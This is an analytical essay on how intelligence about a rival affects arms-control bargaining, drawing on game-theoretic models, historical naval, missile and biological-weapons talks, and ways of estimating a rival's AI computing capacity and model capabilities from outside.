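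Greater uncertainty can make war less likely, but only if uncertainty is already high, learning costs are moderate, and the receiver's strength mostly affects its own costs of war. In one example from Gibilisco and colleagues, interdependence is zero and the cost of learning is 0.05. When the width of the uncertainty passes 0.9, the receiver switches from investigating some of the time to always investigating, and the risk of war drops from about 71 to 67 per cent. They show that no such drop can occur if strength affects only the chance of winning.

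Interdependence also changes the first example. When learning is almost free, talks fail a quarter of the time if interdependence is 0, a sixth of the time if it is 0.5, and almost never if it is 1. In the last case a strong receiver means a weak proposer, so the proposer is willing to offer enough to satisfy even the strongest receiver. This need not conflict with Fey and Ramsay's finding that uncertainty about strength is the greater obstacle to peace. They found that war became unavoidable when it would do little harm, and in this example it would destroy 0.4 of a prize worth 1.

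### Secret tests of AI systems

Gibilisco and colleagues write about war, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. The closest parallel is a government that secretly tests its own country's AI systems, or works out how much computing power it could put into one training run, before a rival proposes limits. If the results are good, it may reject terms it would otherwise have accepted, and both countries continue to race.

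In AI negotiations too, a less generous offer probably gives the other side more reason to investigate before accepting. If Washington proposed a compute threshold that Beijing could only just accept on its current estimates, Beijing would have a strong reason to check those estimates. A more generous proposal would be worse for Washington in itself, but it would give Beijing less reason to check.

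Moderate learning costs may also be a danger in negotiations on AI limits. The institutional gaps that the Asia Society described suggest that learning is currently expensive for both governments. A new testing institute might lower the cost enough to make learning sometimes worthwhile, and the model puts the risk of failure highest at such costs. Governments still have a reason to test AI systems, which is to find out whether they are safe. A government that would run the tests anyway pays nothing extra to learn its bargaining position. In the first example, that would put the risk of failure at 1/6 rather than near 1/3.

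Other features of AI talks fit the model less well. In the model, a refusal ends bargaining and leads to war, but a government that refuses limits on AI can resume talks a year later, although one side may have gained a lasting lead by then. The model also assumes that anything that raises the receiver's breakdown value lowers the proposer's or leaves it unchanged. But a test might show that advanced systems are harder to control than anyone thought. That would lower both breakdown values and make a deal easier to reach, if the government that ran the test could convince the other of the result.

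It is unclear which of the two cases would apply. If both governments thought an unrestrained race would be very harmful and had a fair idea of how they would do in it, the first case would fit better, and secret testing would endanger a deal they would otherwise have reached. If they thought a race would do little harm or had little idea how it would turn out, the second would fit better, and better testing might save some talks that were likely to fail.

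Publicly shared information should be less of a problem, because it does not leave one side knowing more than the other. Gibilisco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tchaouchev of how gunpowder artillery spread in the fifteenth century. Uncertainty about how well cannon worked led to more conflict at first, but conflict declined once states had seen them used in battle and agreed about what they could do.

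### Reports about the rival

A government can also raise the risk that negotiations fail by investigating its rival. Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, describes a 2012 model by Arena and Wolford in which an uninformed country decides how much to spend on arms and how much on intelligence. It then gets a report on its opponent's strength, which is more accurate if it spent more on intelligence. Arena and Wolford show that the country may rationally choose a level of intelligence spending at which some reports make war more likely than if it had bought no intelligence.

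Fey shows that this can happen even without a choice between arms and intelligence. In his model, the rival knows the proposer's chance of winning, but the proposer does not. The proposer initially thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It then gets a single report, which is good news with a probability equal to its true chance of winning and bad news otherwise.

Suppose war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Without a report, the proposer demands 0.9 of the prize, and the risk of war is 0.8. After bad news, it cuts its demand to 0.7, but the risk rises to 0.84. The rival is probably strong and will refuse even many reduced demands. The proposer would lose little by fighting, so it does not cut its demand enough to offset this. After good news, the proposer raises its demand slightly, to 0.92, but the risk falls to 0.67 because the rival is probably weak.

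Either report makes the proposer less uncertain, reducing the variance of its estimate from 1/12 to 1/18. Fey contrasts this with an earlier model by Reed, in which lower variance makes war less likely if the average estimate stays the same. A real report also changes the average, so the proposer changes its demand.

However, Fey's result applies only after the proposer has read the report, which can then raise the risk of war. For a government still deciding whether to buy a report, the two possible reports are equally likely, so buying one lowers the risk on average, from 0.8 to about 0.76 in this example.

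The average risk of war rises only when war is extremely costly. If war cost each side 0.475, a proposer without a report would demand so little that the risk of war was 0.05. Bad news would lead it to demand still less, removing the risk, while good news would lead it to demand more, raising the risk to 0.18. The average would then be 0.09, almost twice the risk without a report. Imperfect intelligence has a similar effect in case B, where the proposer would have made a safe offer if it had known nothing.

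Fey shows that in some circumstances, even after many reports, the risk of war is almost certain to be higher than it was at the start. The risk is guaranteed to fall to zero only in the very long run, as the proposer's uncertainty disappears. If this applies to AI, a government that believes an unrestrained race would be disastrous has the most reason to be careful with a report that its rival is weak, because it is the government most likely to have made a cautious offer without the report.

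### Intelligence or capability

A government that spends money on satellites and analysts cannot spend the same money on chips or weapons. Arena and Wolford's model includes this choice. Case A can illustrate what is at stake for the two sides, though the illustration is not one of their results.

In case A, perfect intelligence raises the proposer's expected payoff by 0.1, to 0.6, and leaves the receiver's at 0.4. Suppose the proposer could instead spend the same amount on capability that raises its own breakdown value by 0.1 and lowers the receiver's by 0.1. Its best offer would then be 0.1, which a weak receiver would accept and a strong one would refuse. The proposer's expected payoff would again be 0.6, but the receiver's would fall to 0.3, and talks would fail half the time, as they do without any spending.

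The proposer is indifferent between buying intelligence and buying capability, although intelligence adds 0.1 to the combined payoff and capability adds nothing. If the intelligence were right only 80 per cent of the time, the proposer would prefer capability, and the two sides together would forgo a gain of 0.08. If the receiver responded by also buying capability, their breakdown values could return to their original levels, leaving both sides poorer.

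With AI, governments are probably even more inclined to invest in capability rather than information. Chips and better models are useful even without talks, while a good estimate of what Beijing would accept is useful mainly in negotiations. A government may therefore buy capability with little thought about how it will affect talks, and leave its negotiators poorly informed.

In a study of intelligence in arms races, Pecht and Tishler (2012) find that a country may gain a substantial advantage in security and welfare by forcing its rival to spend heavily on intelligence. They apply their model to the arms race between Israel and Syria. Similarly, some of Washington's spending on finding Chinese data centres might be a response to China's efforts to hide them.

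### Watching a programme that is still growing

So far the rival's strength has been fixed, but a rival can also build up its programme before talks begin. In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) presents a model he developed with Muhammet Bas, in which one state can invest in nuclear weapons while another imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. The observing state can offer a deal to stop the programme or go to war before it succeeds.

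In this model, poor observation can allow the weapons to appear by surprise, cause repeated crises between the two states over how far the programme has got, or lead the watching state to start a preventive war by mistake. The outcome depends largely on luck, particularly on when the programme makes progress and when the watching state finds out.

A deal can also fail because the state with the weapons programme expects a better one later. The other state will offer more to stop the programme once it has made progress, so the first state may invest in it as much to get better terms as to get the weapons. Coe and Bas find that this prospect can undermine an agreement that would otherwise have worked.

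Intelligence might strengthen this incentive, although this is an inference from Case B. Without intelligence, the proposer offers 0.6 to everyone, so a weak receiver gains nothing by secretly becoming strong. If the proposer can tell weak receivers from strong ones, a weak receiver gets only 0.2 and would give up as much as 0.4 to become strong before the offer arrives. If every weak receiver did this, the proposer would be back to offering 0.6 every time and would gain nothing from its intelligence. In AI talks, a country that expected the terms to depend on its measured computing capacity would have a reason to build data centres before anyone measured it.

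*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) presents an earlier model in which new weapons spread and neither side can monitor the other well enough to enforce a ban. Each state has some chance of acquiring the weapon in every period, and this chance may rise once its rival has it, because the rival has shown that the weapon is possible and may have secrets worth stealing. War is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting.

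A state decides whether to attack based on the shift in power it expects, which may never happen. It may attack to prevent a breakthrough that would not have come, or wait and be surprised by one. Bas and Coe argue that the United States refrained from using force to protect its nuclear monopoly after 1945 partly because it expected the Soviet Union to need a long time to copy the bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

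A government that feared a rival's AI breakthrough would probably tighten export controls or try sabotage before it considered war. It might take those steps instead of negotiating if intelligence suggested that the rival was close to a decisive and lasting lead. If intelligence suggested that the breakthrough was ten years away, there could be time for talks, or the government might decide it didn't need them.

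### Agencies with their own aims

All these models treat a government as a single person who knows whatever its agencies know. In a preliminary draft, *War as an Internal Information Problem*, Davis (2021) separates the leader who makes the offer from the agency that gathers the information. The agency learns whether the country's own capabilities are high, medium or low, and reports to the leader, who cannot check the report.

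Davis assumes that the agency values victory in war more than the leader does. The agency would rather fight than settle unless the country's capabilities are low, in which case the country would be certain to lose. It therefore reports low capabilities honestly. But if it also reported medium capabilities honestly, the leader would offer enough to keep the peace, so the agency calls them high. The leader knows this and can conclude from a report of high capabilities only that they are not low.

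Suppose the country would win a war with probability 0.75 if its capabilities were high and 0.5 if they were medium, that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, and that the three capability levels are equally likely. When the agency reports high capabilities, the leader's best offer to the rival is 0.15. The rival accepts if the report is true and fights if capabilities are really medium, so war happens a third of the time. An honest agency would prevent war. Without an agency, the leader would make the same offer every time, and war would happen two-thirds of the time. Biased information is still useful in this example, but a leader who believed the report would overestimate the country's position.

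In the basic version, the leader knows everything about the rival, and the rival knows the country's capabilities better than its own leader does. Davis concedes that this is implausible but says he assumes it to show that ignorance about one's own side can cause war by itself. He also suggests that a leader may have good reason to ignore advisers who want a different policy, and gives what he calls a speculative example, Donald Trump's neglect of intelligence briefings in his first term.

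Davis counts private organisations among those that may hold the information a leader needs. In AI, the companies that build the leading American models know the most about them. A company that would profit from continued racing presumably has a reason to describe a modest lead as a large one, and officials who relied on it might demand terms that Beijing would reject. A company that wanted its competitors restrained might have the opposite bias. Paying the same company for more reports would not remove either bias, but paying for independent tests might.

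## What did intelligence change in earlier arms talks?

In the models, intelligence can save a deal, shift its terms or make failure more likely, depending on the offer a government would have made without it. Earlier arms talks give some idea of what happens in practice. American codebreakers read Japan's negotiating instructions during a naval conference in 1921–22. American satellites photographed Soviet missile sites about a decade before the two countries limited their missiles. In 1972, Western governments agreed to ban biological weapons while knowing little about Soviet laboratories.

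### Reading Japan's instructions

The Washington Naval Conference, held from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922, produced a treaty limiting the battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers. Japan wanted a ratio of 5-5-3.5, meaning 3.5 tons of Japanese warships for every 5 American and 5 British. The United States wanted 5-5-3. Naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet in a war, according to *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (Ferris, 2015). The treaty set the American ceiling for battleships at 525,000 tons, so the disputed half point came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed.

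The Americans had an advantage in Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a codebreaking office in New York that the State Department and the Army jointly funded. Over a few months it deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages, according to the U.S. Army. The most valuable showed the lowest ratio Japan would accept. Yardley printed it in his memoirs, dated 28 November 1921, two weeks into the conference. In it, the Japanese government told its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States, to try for 10 to 6.5, and to accept 10 to 6, the same as 5 to 3, only if they had to. The Americans held out for 5-5-3 and got it.

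This intelligence was very cheap. The bureau's budget shrank throughout the 1920s, and shortly before it closed in 1929 it had $25,000 a year and a staff of six. Even its larger 1921 budget was tiny compared with the price of a battleship.

Historians disagree about how much the decrypts mattered. According to the U.S. Army's account, knowing Japan's lowest ratio put the American delegation in a powerful position. The NSA, the American codebreaking agency, credits Yardley's bureau with helping the United States to out-negotiate Japan. Ferris is more doubtful. He thinks the same ratio might have emerged without the decrypts, because the United States and Britain both demanded 5-5-3 and had strong bargaining positions, and the *New York Times* guessed Japan's limit without reading any telegrams. But he also calls the decrypts fundamental to what happened, because the Americans learned from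 them that Japan would give way if the United States waited. These judgements are compatible, since the decrypts made it safer to hold out even if holding out would have worked without them.

On either view, the decrypts did not make the treaty possible. If the Americans would otherwise have conceded 3.5, the decrypts moved half a point from Japan to the United States, a transfer like the one in case B. If they would have insisted on 3 anyway, the decrypts only made them more confident. Nothing suggests that Tokyo wrote its instructions for the Americans to read, as a target that expected espionage might do in Solan and Yariv's model.

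The half point also proved less important than it had seemed. Japan, the weakest of the three naval powers, scrapped far fewer ships than the other two and would have fallen much further behind if all three had kept building. The United States gave up the most, and then did not pay for the ships the treaty still allowed. Ferris estimates that the real ratio slipped almost to 5-4-3, with Britain ahead of the United States.

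### Good codebreaking and poor results

Britain had better codebreakers than the United States. They could read the main American and Japanese codes, mostly in real time, but they learned little of value at the Washington conference because Tokyo sent its instructions over cables that Britain could not tap, and the American leaders were at home and had no need to send their plans abroad. When Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by proposing to scrap many battleships, the head of the British delegation had to work out his country's policy while waiting to reply.

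At the next naval conference, in Geneva in 1927, Britain could intercept and read American and Japanese messages, but the talks still collapsed. Britain offered to extend the 5-5-3 ratio to cruisers, but at a tonnage no American government would pay for. The Americans wanted Britain to come down to a level Congress would fund, and Japan wanted 5-5-3.5 for its lighter ships. There was probably no deal that all three would accept, in which case knowing the other side's limits could not have produced one.

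Britain's codebreakers did best at the London conference of 1930, where they seem to have read the messages of all four foreign delegations. They found that Japan's navy was trying to defeat a compromise that Japan's civilian leaders favoured. Britain and the United States then pressed the Japanese government to accept the compromise, but Ferris concludes that this pressure only irritated the officials who were already working for the agreement. The decrypts probably helped more by showing how hard it would be to win support for the treaty in Tokyo, which made Britain more willing to grant Japan some late concessions. This resembles case A, in which information leads to a better offer, although Ferris notes that ordinary diplomatic sources indicated the same difficulty.

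Despite this success, British intelligence did not discover that Japan's modern heavy cruisers weighed about a third more than its navy had declared. The difference of 35,000 tons came from cheating or inexperienced design. Japan's true share in the lighter classes of warship was 3.8. Its civilian negotiators did not know about the extra weight either, so their telegrams could not have revealed it.

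The role of codebreaking at the Washington conference became public in 1930–31, as did the British and American pressure on Tokyo. Ferris argues that these disclosures discredited both naval treaties in Japan, along with the liberals who had signed them. A government deciding what a decrypt is worth would have to allow for the damage if its rival found out, even ten years later.

### Counting Soviet missiles

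In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. Many Americans began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. According to the CIA (1975), the real problem was a large gap in information, which secret agents, intercepted communications and photographs together closed in late 1961. The official estimates changed as follows.

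| Estimate made | Date it refers to | Operational Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|
| By early 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 |
| October 1963 | October 1963 | 105–120 |

By April 1960 a small group of American analysts had concluded that the only working Soviet ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam, but the official figure stayed high for more than a year. Just before the revision in September 1961, the agencies' figures for the middle of that year ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum that the State Department has published.

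The revised estimate appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Censors removed the passages that identify the new evidence, but the CIA reprints the estimate in its volume on CORONA, the first American photographic satellite programme. Analysts had learned that deployed missile sites closely resembled those at the test ranges, so they knew what to look for. They believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be.

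The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed, estimating that the Soviet Union already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. The Air Force operated America's own ICBMs, so it stood to gain from a larger threat, much like the biased agency in Davis's model. In October 1963, according to published State Department figures, analysts counted 18 launch complexes with about 220 launchers at various stages of construction. Of these, 105–120 were operational, which was within the range forecast in September 1961 and less than half the Air Force figure.

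### From photographs to limits

The ability to see launch sites from space probably made limits on them easier to negotiate. Each side could rely on its own count of the other's launchers. Neither had to admit inspectors, an issue over which talks on a complete nuclear test ban had broken down in 1963. Cheating would also have been slow. The September 1961 estimate gave 18 months as a fast time for preparing a site and predicted that any major construction programme would be detected. This is an inference from the estimates, but the agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), did rely on national technical means of verification, such as satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its weapons from them.

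Satellite photographs seem to have helped make an arms deal between the United States and the Soviet Union possible, but only after both sides wanted one. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013) reports that the Soviet Union rejected President Lyndon Johnson's 1964 proposal to freeze strategic nuclear weapons, probably because it feared being locked into second place. By 1968 it had largely caught up and was more willing to talk. This suggests that the balance of forces determined when the talks could begin. Satellites then helped determine what the two sides could limit.

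Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, explains part of the result differently. SALT I produced a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles. Cooper argues that limited American arms-building gave Moscow a reason to accept the treaty, though he admits that the cause is hard to establish. The two explanations are compatible, since a state may need leverage to get its rival to negotiate and satellites to check that the rival complies.

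The satellites also left a lot unknown. Nelson describes the uncertainty about capabilities during SALT I as extraordinary. The Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missile defence. At the signing, the United States had 1,054 land-based ICBMs and the Soviet Union about 1,618, including those under construction. But the United States was well ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, and a photograph of a closed silo could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried. The interim agreement limited launchers but allowed the number of warheads to grow.

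Negotiating was also a way to gather intelligence. When President Gerald Ford met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev at Vladivostok in 1974, one American aim was to find out what the Soviet arsenal contained and what would count as an equal American force, according to Nelson (2018) in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*. The meeting produced a framework for the next agreement. But using talks to gather intelligence can also make them harder. Nelson notes that during SALT I, each side suspected the other of negotiating only to extract information.

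### A ban signed in ignorance

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, a few weeks before the missile agreements. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons and had little firm evidence about the size of the programme, but they signed the treaty banning such weapons anyway. Britain, which had proposed the ban, accepted that nobody could verify it in the ordinary sense. President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, so the United States had little to lose from a treaty and would at least gain a Soviet promise to do the same. In the terms of the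 bargaining model, almost any ban was better for the United States than its breakdown value, so it had little reason to gather intelligence before signing. This is an inference from the American position, and it does not mean that the ignorance was harmless.

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes set up in the following years. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not prove it. The scale of the programme became clearer in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme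 in 1992. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

Perfect intelligence in 1972 would have revealed the existing military work, but not the institutes founded later. It might have led Western governments to insist on inspections, which Moscow would probably have refused. If so, ignorance made it easier to sign a ban that one of its main parties then broke. A government can therefore have too little reason to investigate before a deal when signing demands little of it, even if not knowing later does it serious harm.

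### Limiting what can be counted

Ships and missile silos were easier to limit than biological weapons because outsiders could count them. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign observers could watch, and a missile complex was visible from orbit. A photograph of a biological laboratory shows only the building, and the equipment inside may make vaccines or weapons, so an outsider needs to know what the staff are doing and why. Western governments learned what Soviet laboratories were doing mainly from a defector, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

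Negotiators can also limit the wrong thing because it is easier to see. Nelson argues that when weapons are hard to compare, negotiators tend to simplify the problem by counting them. She cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that measuring the weapons each side has is much easier than estimating what would happen if they used them. The Washington treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, and competition moved to cruisers. The interim agreement of 1972 capped missile launchers, and both countries went on to add warheads. By inference, limits on training compute could have a similar weakness, given Daley's point about better algorithms.

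In her larger argument, Nelson distinguishes between risk, when a government knows the odds of each possible outcome, and uncertainty, when it doesn't. The bargaining models in the earlier sections assume known odds, such as an even chance that the rival is strong. Nelson thinks arms negotiators rarely have such odds and that even their intelligence estimates deserve little confidence. The American agencies of 1961 fit her description, since they could not agree whether the Soviet Union had a handful of launchers or more than a hundred.

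She finds that governments often respond to uncertainty by seeking a narrow, short agreement with numerical ceilings. Such agreements are easier to reach but less durable, because they address only one danger. Her evidence comes from case studies and 43 negotiations and agreements. She recommends broader agreements that keep supplying information and that the parties can adapt when technology or politics changes.

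SALT I fits this argument well. The two sides agreed while very unsure about each other, and their agreement on offensive missiles was narrow and temporary. Nelson's best example of the alternative is the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited five categories of heavy equipment and required annual exchanges of data and regular inspections. Weeks before the signing, Western governments discovered that the Soviet army had moved almost 80,000 pieces of equipment out of the area the treaty would cover. This damaged trust, but the treaty took effect and operated until Russia suspended its participation in 2007.

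The Biological Weapons Convention complicates Nelson's preference for broad agreements. It covers a whole class of weapons, has no time limit and remains in force, yet it did not stop the Soviet programme. It lacked the inspections and data exchanges that made the European treaty useful. So breadth alone does not reduce uncertainty, and a treaty can last for decades while a party violates it. Nelson's argument also implies a limit to what intelligence gathered before talks can achieve. Even with the best estimate of a rival's present forces, a government would not know what weapons the rival will invent or who will lead it in ten years.

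### Talks that never began

These three cases cannot show how often intelligence makes agreements possible. If two governments never opened talks because neither could tell how strong the other was, there would be no conference to study and probably few records of the decision. Better information might have helped most in those missing cases. Nelson's 43 cases have the same problem, since they too are negotiations that took place and the agreements that resulted.

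The surviving records are also uneven. Historians know about the Japanese telegrams because Yardley published them, and about the missile estimates because the American government declassified them. Ferris warns that leaders often do not say how they interpreted intelligence or acted on it, so historians have to infer its influence. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that Soviet documents are scarce, which makes it hard to judge whether a negotiation succeeded. Much of the missile case depends on the explanation for the Soviet refusal in 1964, which is a Western scholar's judgement of what Moscow probably feared.

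## How much of a rival's AI programme can be seen from outside?

As with Soviet missiles, outsiders can observe only some parts of a country's AI programme. They can find large data centres, estimate how many chips the country makes, and test any model its companies release. It is much harder to learn what a company's researchers have discovered, what unreleased models it has, what a training run is for, or what the country's leaders intend.

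### Data centres and power

Data centres are the easiest part to see. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a public database of them, built from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse. Analysts count the cooling units and the fans on each one to estimate how much heat the site can remove. From that they work out the site's IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI thinks its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time.

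The next step is to infer which chips the owner probably installed, given what it was buying at the time. Epoch AI expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. Analysts judged that the first building was operating in June 2025 because satellite images showed its cooling fans turning. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with 170 MW of IT power and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

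The database covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. Beijing can therefore probably learn more about American sites from public sources than Washington can about Chinese ones. Both governments also have their own satellites and agents, so they probably know at least what the database shows.

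These estimates go out of date quickly. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the largest site now has about three times the capacity of the largest a year ago.

### Chip purchases

Analysts estimate chip supplies from factory output, trade and company accounts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put Huawei's shipments of its Ascend AI chips at 507,000 in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI based its estimate on the supply of the specialised memory that AI chips need. It calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. A negotiator could rely on that conclusion without knowing exactly how much memory is smuggled.

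Domestic production is only part of China's supply. CFR, an American think tank, estimated that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An estimate of China's future capacity therefore depends partly on which sales Washington allows. A count of the chips in China also leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

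### From power to training compute

Suppose analysts find a site with 100 MW of IT power. If each accelerator (AI chip) needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the surrounding equipment, the site holds roughly 71,000 accelerators. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that over a 90-day training run (7.8 million seconds), the run uses 71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

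The figure of 1.4 kW is plausible. Horinger uses 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or 1.2 kW each. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and almost twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes most leading developers use 8-bit arithmetic for training. The 40 per cent efficiency and the 90-day training run are assumptions, since a satellite image shows neither how efficiently the chips work nor when a run starts and ends.

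The table changes one input at a time. The ranges for utilisation and length are illustrative.

| Input changed | Range | Training compute (10²⁶ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.2 |
| IT power | 71–140 MW | 1.6–3.1 |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1–1.2 kW | 1.5–2.6 |
| Arithmetic | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2.2 or 4.4 |
| Utilisation | 30–50% | 1.7–2.8 |
| Length of run | 45–180 days | 1.1–4.4 |
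| All of these together | Lowest to highest | 0.4–18 |

The highest result is about 45 times the lowest. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, but an analyst with only this information could not be sure that a run at the site would exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The calculation also assumes that the operator uses all the site's chips for one run, and using half of them would halve the total.

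On the same assumptions, Horinger could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Horinger could do that many in about two days if Huawei's chips are as efficient as assumed. A site's power therefore indicates the largest training run it could carry out, but actual runs may be far smaller.

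### Released models

Anyone can test a model once its developer has released it. Most leading Chinese developers make their best models open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Evaluators usually express how far a model is behind the leading models as a lag, which is how long ago the leading models were as good as the one they are testing.

Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Two other estimates cover only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. One is the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the other is an October analysis listed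 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Comparison | Skills | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with American ones, since 2023 | General | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models with closed ones, January–May 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | General | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models | General | 6 |
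| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models | Cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with closed models | Cyber | 6–7 |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI found a lag of eight months, using benchmarks it had chosen in advance, some of them non-public. UK AISI found a lag of four or five months on short cyber tasks, but nearly seven for GLM-5.2 on simulated attacks against a whole network. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills had narrowed. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from this.

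Differences in scores can give another impression. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only 3 per cent behind their American rivals on one benchmark. The following month, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both could be right, because a percentage difference in scores does not translate directly into months.

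A single release can also mislead a government about a rival's overall abilities. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model had beaten leading American systems in a test of front-end coding. A government that changed its negotiating position on the day of the headline would have been reacting mainly to that test. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind in cyber skills. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. The comparison of overall cyber ability was less certain, because Kimi K3's score came from a single benchmark.

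### Publications and staff

Developers also publish technical details, especially when they release a model's weights. Epoch AI gives training-compute estimates for DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, but none for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. In this respect, outsiders can learn more about China's leading companies than about America's.

Company accounts can also indicate what a developer can afford. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, which would cover only a small part of the cost of a large data centre, although investors could supply much more.

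Developers' claims still need checking. The delivery company Meituan has said that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is plausible. It also examines technical claims in a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Such a leak may cover plans that a company would never publish, but nobody can count on another.

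Information about staff is a weaker guide. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work. This gives some indication of how many people China can recruit, but little of what they have discovered.

### Better algorithms

Outsiders usually learn of better algorithms late, if at all, so they can badly misjudge a rival's capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released a version of Qwen3. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 100 times as many as Qwen3, yet the two models scored 147.4 and 145.8 on its capabilities index. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, and Qwen3 may have learned from the outputs of larger models. Even so, an analyst who compared the two programmes by compute alone would have expected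 a far larger difference in scores.

Models trained with similar compute also differ in capability. Eight models in Epoch AI's data, released between May 2025 and January 2026, were each trained with between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations, but their scores range from 140.8 to 148.2. That 7.4-point spread is almost as large as the average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models, so an analyst who knew exactly how much compute a rival had used could still misjudge its capability by several months.

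The error grows as information about a rival's methods gets older. Suppose that each year's research lets developers reach the same capability with between a quarter and a half of the compute needed the year before. After two years, they would need between a sixteenth and a quarter as much, which is a fourfold range. An analyst who did not know the rate would have to multiply the 45-fold range in the compute estimate by four, making it about 180-fold.

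### Unreleased models

Public tests reveal little about models that companies keep to themselves. CAISI has tested Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer considered too dangerous for general release. But it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by downloading the published weights, so the result would have been the same even if Z.ai had a better model it had not released.

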